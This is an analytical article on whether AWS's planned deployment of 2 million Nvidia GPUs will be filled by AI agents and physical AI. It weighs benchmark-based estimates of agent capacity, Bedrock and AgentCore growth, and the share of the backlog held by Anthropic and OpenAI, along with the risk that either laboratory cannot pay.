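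The AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. A Blackwell Ultra GPU can serve 57.5 agents running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. In the central mix, AWS's 2 million GPUs have the computing power of about 4.3 million Blackwell Ultras, so they could run about 250 million such agents at once.

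Wccftech also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, but multiplying that by 6.7 GW would be a mistake. The two results together imply 0.94 kW per GPU, which is less than the 1.4 kW maximum of the chip alone, so the benchmark's megawatt cannot cover a whole data center running at its rated power.

The best models need much more computing per agent than DeepSeek's model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) projects how many chips the industry could make from the high-bandwidth memory shipped between 2025 and 2027. Running nonstop, top-tier agents on those chips would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek's model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. At 57.5 agents per Blackwell Ultra, that implies hardware equivalent to roughly 33 million Blackwell Ultras.

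AWS's order is about 13 percent of that. If these GPUs ran only top-tier agents, the agents would work as many hours as 18 million to 91 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Even a third of the GPUs would match the hours of 6 million to 30 million people. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, and an agent may spend many of its hours on failed attempts. Still, a few popular coding tools would not be enough to fill this many GPUs, so agents would have to become a normal part of office work.

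### Physical AI happens partly outside the data center

Developers of robots and self-driving vehicles use data centers to simulate a warehouse or street, generate artificial camera images and sensor readings (*synthetic data*), and train the model that will control the machine. The finished model runs on a small computer inside the machine, because a distant server might respond too late to prevent a collision. Nvidia sells its Jetson modules for this onboard computing, and they are not among the 2 million GPUs.

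Amazon Robotics, which builds the robots in Amazon's warehouses, is the only user the companies describe in any detail. It is adopting Nvidia's Jetson, Omniverse simulation software and Isaac robotics platform, according to StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*. It rents GPUs from AWS to simulate and train robots, generate synthetic data, plan routes and check that the simulations match real warehouses.

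Some of that work will probably not use the GPUs in the August plan either. Isaac's simulator needs ray-tracing hardware to produce realistic images, and Nvidia's largest AI chips have generally lacked it. AWS offers graphics-oriented GPUs for this work, including the RTX PRO 4500, which StorageReview lists separately from the 2 million. Training a robot's model could use GPUs from the plan, but AWS's own Trainium chips compete with them. Amazon named NEURA Robotics, a German maker of humanoid robots, among the start-ups adopting Trainium.

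Neither company has published how many GPUs physical AI uses or how much revenue it generates. For some sense of scale, Amazon has more than 1 million robots in its warehouses and reportedly doubled its number of robotic arms in 2026. If each robot required one GPU-hour of simulation and training a week (an invented figure), the fleet would keep about 6,000 GPUs busy, or 0.3 percent of the deployment. The real requirement depends little on the number of robots, since thousands of identical machines can share one model.

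For physical AI to use even 5 percent of the GPUs, customers would have to rent 100,000 of them, at about $4.1 billion a year under the central cost estimate. A few carmakers and well-funded robotics companies could conceivably spend that much by 2028, particularly if robots need training runs as large as those for language models. So far there is no public sign of such spending at AWS.

### The evidence of demand for agents

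The most useful evidence is Amazon's figures for Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use models from many developers. According to Millward, Jassy said on the October call that the number of tokens Bedrock handled had grown nearly 17-fold in a year and that spending by Fortune 500 companies had grown nearly sevenfold. Customers had already spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined.

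Growth in tokens overstates growth in computing. If all customers' spending grew as fast as that of the Fortune 500, the average price of a token fell by almost 60 percent. Price cuts could explain the drop, but so could a shift from chat to agents, which mostly read cheap cached tokens.

Tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, and they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. Use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, tripled in one quarter, according to Millward's July report. Amazon gave no absolute numbers for agent deployments or Kiro use, and fast growth is easier from a small base.

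Use inside the AI laboratories is growing even faster. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured use by what OpenAI's researchers would have paid for their coding agents at public prices. Ordinary companies are unlikely to match that pace, because the researchers build the product and presumably do not pay for it themselves.

Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing capacity rose only 2.6 times, and most of the difference comes from newer chips that serve agents more efficiently. The 4.6 figure measures how much work the installed chips could do, not how much work customers wanted from them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.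 Bedrock's 17-fold growth fits that finding, although part of that growth came from adding new models, including OpenAI's.

Jassy's statements that AWS will be short of capacity through 2027 also suggest strong demand. By October, he could see customers' plans for very large deals into 2029. But a shortage exists only at a given price, and customers who fear one may reserve more than they need.

Li and Bye give the best reason to doubt that demand will keep up with supply. If only a fifth of the computing power they project served paying customers at current prices, it would generate $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in revenue a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, which would narrow the gap in dollars but also leave less money to pay for the chips. Li and Bye therefore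 consider a glut possible.

### How much of the backlog comes from two laboratories?

AWS's backlog was $364 billion in March 2026, $496 billion in June and $578 billion in September. The March figure did not yet include Anthropic's latest contract, according to Belcourt, a site that summarises company results. That contract's minimum of $110 billion equals 83 percent of the rise from March to June. The $82 billion added between June and September is a better sign of broad demand, though Amazon does not break it down by customer.

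AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the two laboratories' contracts with Amazon at $248 billion.

| Customer | Commitment to AWS | Average per year | Share of the September backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | $11 billion | Up to 19% |
| OpenAI | $38 billion over seven years and $100 billion over eight | $18 billion | Up to 24% |
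| **Both** | **$248 billion** | **$29 billion** | **Up to 43%** |

The shares are upper limits because AWS has already delivered some of this computing and removed it from the backlog.

Amazon says much of the money, including part of OpenAI's $100 billion expansion, will pay for Trainium instead of Nvidia GPUs. If the backlog includes all of the $225 billion that customers had committed to Trainium by April, at most about $350 billion remains for Nvidia GPUs and everything else AWS sells. Owning and running the 2 million GPUs for five years would cost about $414 billion. Existing contracts therefore cannot cover the whole deployment, and AWS is counting on customers it has not yet signed.

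### If a laboratory cannot pay

Anthropic can cancel its contract with Amazon only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in contracts with all suppliers.

Even a strict contract is worth only as much as the customer can pay. Anthropic looks safe for now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, against $69.8 billion due to all its suppliers over the next 12 months. But as of June, its own customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

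OpenAI may be the bigger risk. Its payments to AWS would average $18 billion a year, more than a third of its annualized revenue of nearly $50 billion in September, and it owes much larger sums to Oracle and Microsoft. Investors had believed its revenue was about $70 billion. When the lower figure came out on 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent and Oracle's fell 6 percent (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). The gap came from a difference in accounting, not lost sales, so a real shortfall would presumably hit suppliers harder.

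If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped paying, AWS would lose roughly 6 to 10 percent of its current annual revenue. AWS could easily rent the idle machines to others in today's shortage, but either company would most likely fail after demand for AI had weakened everywhere. Rents would then be falling too, perhaps below the $6.74 per GPU-hour that AWS needs to break even.

Bedrock would not fully protect AWS in that case, because it sells the laboratories' models. Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). So Bedrock's growth and AWS's backlog from Anthropic are partly the same demand, counted when companies pay to use Claude and again when Anthropic pays for the computers that run it.

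### Are "agentic" and "physical" just labels?

A sceptic could say that we learn nothing about the order from the terms "agentic" and "physical AI". Nvidia sells the same Rubin systems for training, chat, agents and scientific work, and AWS can move a GPU from one use to another whenever a customer's job ends. Companies also have an obvious reason to use popular terms to describe a purchase they would have made anyway.

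The work on physical AI is real, but nothing published suggests that it had much influence on the size of AWS's GPU order.

The case for agents is stronger because they use many CPUs, while chat uses few. OpenAI negotiated an option on tens of millions of CPUs, and 鲍 reports that customers' commitments to Graviton grew more than 20-fold in a year. Reinforcement learning also uses many CPUs, but developers now do much of it to make models better at using tools. This CPU demand and the growth of AgentCore and Kiro make it unlikely that "agentic" is only a new name for the old workload.

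The estimate that agents will use a third to a half of GPU time starts from Jassy's statement that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. It assumes that inference takes up 65 percent of GPU time. If one request in ten comes from an agent and uses 15 times the tokens of a chat request, agents account for 63 percent of all tokens. At one in five, they account for 79 percent. Caching reduces the computing needed for those tokens, so half to three quarters seems a reasonable range for agents' share of inference, which gives 33 to 49 percent of all GPU time.

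The share could be higher by 2028 if agents keep growing faster than other uses. It would be well over half if it included training the models that agents depend on. AWS could not count on that training to use the GPUs if demand for agents fell short, because the laboratories pay for much of it expecting to sell agents later.
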